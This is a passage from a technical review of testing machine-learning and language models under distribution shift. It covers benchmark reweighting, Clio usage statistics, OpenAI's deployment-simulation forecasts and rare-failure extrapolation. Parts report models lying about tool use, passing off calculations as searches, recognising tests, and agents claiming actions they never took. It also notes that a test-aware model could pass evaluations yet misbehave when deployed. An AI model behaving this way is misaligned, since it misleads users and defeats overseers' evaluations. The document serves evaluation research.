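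Stavropoulos reduces this to λ + ε by training for a different goal, shift multiaccuracy. This requires that, for every rule f in the class, the share of deployment inputs on which the model h disagrees with f exceed f's training error by at most ε. Neither quantity involves deployment labels. Let f be a rule whose training and deployment errors sum to λ. The deployment error of h is at most f's deployment error plus the share of deployment inputs on which h and f disagree. That share is at most f's training error plus ε, so the deployment error of h is at most λ + ε.

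To find h, the algorithm first trains a multiaccurate predictor on the training data, much as MCBoost does, and then applies the test for fixed models. But Stavropoulos proves that, for noisy linear classifiers with Gaussian training inputs, statistical-query algorithms need time n^Ω(1/ε) to achieve the better guarantee.

The original TDS paper proves that no algorithm can replace λ in the guarantee with a smaller multiple of it. Suppose the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, and their labels either follow the training rule or are all reversed. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart, and completeness requires it to accept. A model that is right about nearly every input in the first case is wrong about nearly every input in the second, where λ is 1. Stavropoulos notes that λ generally cannot be estimated without deployment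 labels.

A learner that is not allowed to reject or abstain can fail badly even when each input keeps the same label. If all training inputs have x₁ = −1 and all deployment inputs have x₁ = +1, the training labels may carry no information about the deployment labels. Earlier work on the hardness of domain adaptation studies this kind of difficulty. The TDS paper cites one such work, a 2012 paper by Ben-David and Urner, for cases where training data carry too little information about deployment.

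These TDS and PQ guarantees are theorems, so they do not show how well the algorithms work on real data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a different method on real datasets, including the twelve in the TableShift collection. The method separates changes in the population from changes in how software produces the model's features. For example, if an update stopped the mail system from recognising some links, fraudulent messages would arrive marked "no link", and the correct label for a given set of recorded features would change. The method estimates both kinds of change and applies them to labelled reference data to predict the model's current performance. In controlled experiments, treating the two separately generally made the predictions more accurate.

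## How are language models tested against the inputs they meet in use?

A language model reads its input text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). There are infinitely many possible texts, so a uniform distribution over them requires a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 20 tokens, 99.999% of possible prompts are exactly 20 tokens long, and almost all of them are gibberish. If a particular 20-token question makes up one in a billion real prompts, its density ratio is 10^91, which makes the ratio bound useless.

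Testers use benchmarks rather than the inputs a model meets in use. A benchmark is usually a set of prompts that someone wrote or gathered, with each prompt counting equally toward the score. The score estimates performance in use only if the prompts are a representative sample of that use. OpenAI reported, in an account of its experience with language model misuse, that existing benchmark datasets often did not reflect the risks it saw in practice.

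### Other weights, other rankings

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, studied how weighting all prompts equally affects model rankings. They ran 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks and recorded each model's score on each prompt. They then shuffled each model's scores among the prompts, which preserves its average but breaks any link with the other models' scores. The real scores formed much clearer clusters than the shuffled ones on three of the benchmarks. This may be partly because some prompts are harder than others for every model.

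Weighting the prompts unequally based on these clusters moved some models by as many as five places in the ranking. Ailem and colleagues also tried 100,000 sets of random weights, which shifted accuracies by up to 10% on three benchmarks. On ANLI, a test of logical inference with 1,200 prompts, the top two models swapped places under about half of these random weightings.

The random weights are a weaker test than they appear, because the shifts are about as large as chance would produce on any test of this size. With n prompts and an accuracy of p, weights drawn this way give the score a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/(n + 1)). For 1,200 prompts and an accuracy of 70%, that is 1.3 percentage points, and the most extreme of 100,000 draws would be almost six points from the average. The top two models on ANLI were also practically tied.

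Real uses can change a ranking far more, because they raise the weight of a whole kind of prompt at once. In the earlier example, moving deployment onto one half of the test set reversed the order of the two models. Similarly, the top model on a benchmark of mostly mathematics problems may be the wrong choice for a company whose requests are mostly about writing.

Dividing prompts by subject may not separate a model's failures from its successes, though. Ailem and colleagues found that prompts with similar wording tended to have similar results on only one of the four benchmarks, a set of news articles to summarise. On ANLI, the results instead matched people's notes about why a model had gone wrong, such as failing to add up numbers.

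### Counting what people ask for

To weight a benchmark by use, a developer has to know how often each kind of request occurs, preferably without staff reading private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this. A language model summarises the topic of each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries with k-means clustering, and a model names each group. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a final check removes any description that still reveals private information.

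In a random sample of one million conversations with Claude, more than 10% were about developing web and mobile applications. The sample included free and Pro users but not business customers. A test set weighted by occupations' shares of employment would give this category far less weight, because software developers are a much smaller share of the workforce. Such a test set would still be useful, but it would not measure performance on current traffic.

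On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category. If the other 6% are in the wrong category, the estimated category shares are off by at most six percentage points in total variation distance. For a model whose error ranges from 1% in the easiest category to 21% in the hardest, the error weighted by those shares is off by at most 0.06 × 20, or 1.2 points. Classifying more conversations would not reduce this inaccuracy. But a run of 100,000 conversations costs only about $49, so a developer can afford to update the shares often.

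The privacy rules also remove rare uses from the count. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. In a sample of one million, that minimum would hide any use rarer than 0.005%. Clio also describes only what people ask, so a team can use it to weight its tests but not to forecast how a new model will behave.

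### Replaying conversations with a new model

The most direct way to get representative prompts is to reuse real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this for a model it has not yet released:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything in the conversation up to that point.
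2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grading model check each reply for every known kind, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. The median forecast error over several releases was a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, which Williams and colleagues made from conversations with GPT-5.2. Rates are per 100,000 replies. The last column shows the error of a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rate.

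| Category | Forecast | Rate after release | Forecast off by | "No change" off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Awareness of being tested | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2× | 4.7× |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a search.)

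Across all 20 categories, the "no change" forecast also had a median error of about 1.5×. Deployment simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20, and the planned statistical test gave no evidence that it was better overall. Williams and colleagues point out that it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×. But "no change" is by definition wrong by at least 1.5× in those categories, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

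Simulation compares more favourably with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the existing tests predicted 7. When smaller changes are included, simulation predicted 20 of 27 and the existing tests 16.

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then revised them afterwards, when they had improved the simulation but had not yet looked at the outcomes, so OpenAI's description of the forecasts as pre-registered needs some qualification. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made their method look worse. All these figures also compare one output of the graders with another, so a grader that missed half of all lies both before and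 after release would not make the forecast look less accurate.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how its tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The change in users' messages between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 therefore mattered less than those differences did. However, the two models are similar, and a much more capable model could change how people use it much more.

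Replayed conversations also avoid the problem that models recognise artificial tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 98.9% to 100% of conversations in six groups of conventional evaluations. The total variation distance between each of these six groups and real use is therefore at least about 0.935, the difference between 98.9% and 5.4%. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass all these evaluations and still misbehave in deployment. Reweighting the test items could not correct for this, because hardly any of them resemble real use.

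Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in return for free access to ChatGPT. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. For 95% of the forecasts, the predicted rate of misaligned behavior was within a factor of 11 of the rate in production. When Williams and colleagues compared forecasts for three of the models, the average error was 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent private data.

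The public data worked worst for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is unsurprising, since two thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages.

### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example, and the researchers assumed that their search would notice any kind that appeared ten times. One success supports this assumption, since a replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. In the study's audit of about 700,000 real replies, a kind that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

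Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the selection. OpenAI has since announced LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable data for safety evaluation. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million conversations and a classifier flags 0.1% of traffic, which contains 80% of the failures. A sample of 100,000 flagged conversations would then contain about 80 failures, compared with an average of 0.1 in a random sample of that size. But a sample of 100,000 unflagged conversations would probably contain no failures, so the estimate would usually leave out the 20% that the classifier misses.

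Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate instead in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply once might get a harmful one the next time. The elicitation probability p of a prompt is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a particular sentence, the tester can calculate p directly from the model's word probabilities, even when p is far too small to observe by trial and error. Otherwise, the tester has to estimate p from many sampled replies.

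The method gives each test prompt the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line:

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

To forecast the most dangerous prompt among n, it extends the line to a share of 1/n.

Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples, explains the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line far enough into the tail. Under this assumption, −ln p for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

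Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 typically has a failure probability of p = 10^−6, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has p = 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. Continuing this trend gives 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000. If users send 100,000 such prompts once each, the trend implies about a one-in-eight chance of at least one failure. Most of that risk comes from the many prompts that are less dangerous than the worst one. An ordinary test with one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find no failures, and by the 3/N rule it could show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

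Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts, written by a language model, that ask for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared it with fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The last two rows are for tests of 1,000 prompts.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
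|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecast. In a smaller, more realistic experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

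These experiments increased the number of prompts at most a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use is a millionfold increase, which Jones and colleagues argue needs only slightly more extrapolation. That is too optimistic, because the line is fitted to ten prompts and the theory does not specify how large a test must be before those ten represent the tail. If one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always triggers the failure, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing all of them, and nothing in the other prompts would show that they exist.

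### When the model changes its own inputs

An agent is a model that uses tools, for instance to edit files or send requests to other software. Its first input comes from a user, but many of its later inputs are results of its own actions. The deployment distribution therefore depends on the model, and replacing the model changes the distribution even if users behave as before.

Suppose a customer-service agent handles refunds. The current model checks each order first, so the message "refund failed" appears in only 2% of its cases. The new model doesn't check, and the message appears in 20% of its cases. The new model mishandles 10% of cases with the message and 0.1% of the others. Its error rate is therefore 0.3% on the current model's logs but 2.1% in its own deployment, seven times as high. The message is ten times as common in that deployment, so the ratio bound on the error rate is 3%.

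Small differences between models can add up over a long task. Suppose two models' action distributions differ by at most 0.005 in total variation distance at every step, and their tools respond in the same way. After 200 steps, the distance between their distributions over whole tasks can reach 1 − 0.995^200, or about 0.63. Replaying a single reply can't reveal this accumulated difference, because the current model produced everything that came before that reply.

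Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI employees and gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A separate model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model lacked the additional material.

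This is good evidence that the simulated tools are realistic when the new agent does roughly what the old one did. Williams and colleagues note that the original session is less useful when the new agent takes a substantially different path. Old logs are also most misleading about the new agent's inputs in those cases.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore AISI, a government AI safety institute, recommends testing the whole product, including its tools, filters and any memory of earlier sessions. Testers should have the same access as users, but the product should be isolated from live systems. The paper also recommends checking the steps an agent took as well as the outcome, because an agent can claim to have done something it never did. When an agent can reach a goal by several routes, the test should check the result, such as whether the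 right file changed, rather than require a fixed sequence of actions.

The institute advises evaluators to list the kinds of cases, choose a suitable number of each, and deliberately include edge cases for higher-risk systems. This makes the test better at finding rare problems, but evaluators must then weight each kind by its frequency in use, which for an agent means its frequency under the new model. They can measure those frequencies directly in a small, closely watched release.

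### Inputs that the logs lack

A log covers only the traffic the developer is able and willing to analyse. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, API users, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. If a sample covers 40% of use and the failure rate in the rest is ten times as high, the overall rate is 6.4 times the measured one, and a larger sample from the same 40% would not reveal the difference.

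Logs also become outdated. Williams and colleagues found that the median change in misbehaviour rates was larger within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although product updates during that time may explain some of the change. They now think a sample of the most recent conversations might have been better than their sample, which covered a longer period.

A recent sample still can't contain uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can work on a task for a day but its predecessor could work for only an hour, few people will have given the predecessor day-long tasks. As with the fraudulent messages with attachments, which never occurred in last year's mail, reweighting the old data can't estimate the error on these tasks, so someone has to write test cases for them before release.

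Attackers are a harder problem because they choose inputs that make the model fail. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A prompt that bypasses the model's safeguards might occur once in ten million conversations until someone publishes it, and once in a thousand a week later. Its density ratio is then 10,000, so the average failure rate before publication is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

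Developers also search directly for inputs that cause failures, a practice called red-teaming. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss others because it uses the wrong kind of attack. Some misuse isn't visible in any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were trying to generate spam.

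### Which theorems apply

Several earlier results apply to language models if an automatic or human grader decides what counts as a failure. Let ℓ(x) be the probability that the model's reply to prompt x is a failure. The average of ℓ(x) over deployment prompts takes the place of the deployment error, and Hoeffding's inequality, the ratio and total variation bounds, and the formulas for stratified tests all hold for it. A random sample of 18,445 logged prompts, with one reply each, therefore measures a new model's failure rate on that traffic to within one percentage point, however long the prompts are.

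Measuring rare failures requires a larger sample. Estimating a rate of 20 in 100,000 to within a fifth of its value takes about 480,000 independent replies. Replies from the same user or conversation provide less information than independent ones, and clustered standard errors account for this.

The lifting theorems and the results on correlated features don't apply to language models. They assume binary features and a correct rule from a suitable class, and nobody has shown that prompts divide into a few simple pieces or that their features are weakly correlated. These results can still suggest designs. For example, a company that routes requests to several specialised models could copy the 2025 lifter by choosing the routing rule based on its error on conversations not used in training.

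Developers could also adapt the tests for harmful shifts by recording how often the model refuses, calls a tool or writes code on each kind of request, then comparing those rates between the test set and live traffic. In TDS learning, matching averages guarantee a low error because the correct rule comes from a known class. Without such a class, a mismatch is still a good reason to label new conversations, but a match doesn't guarantee that the error is low.
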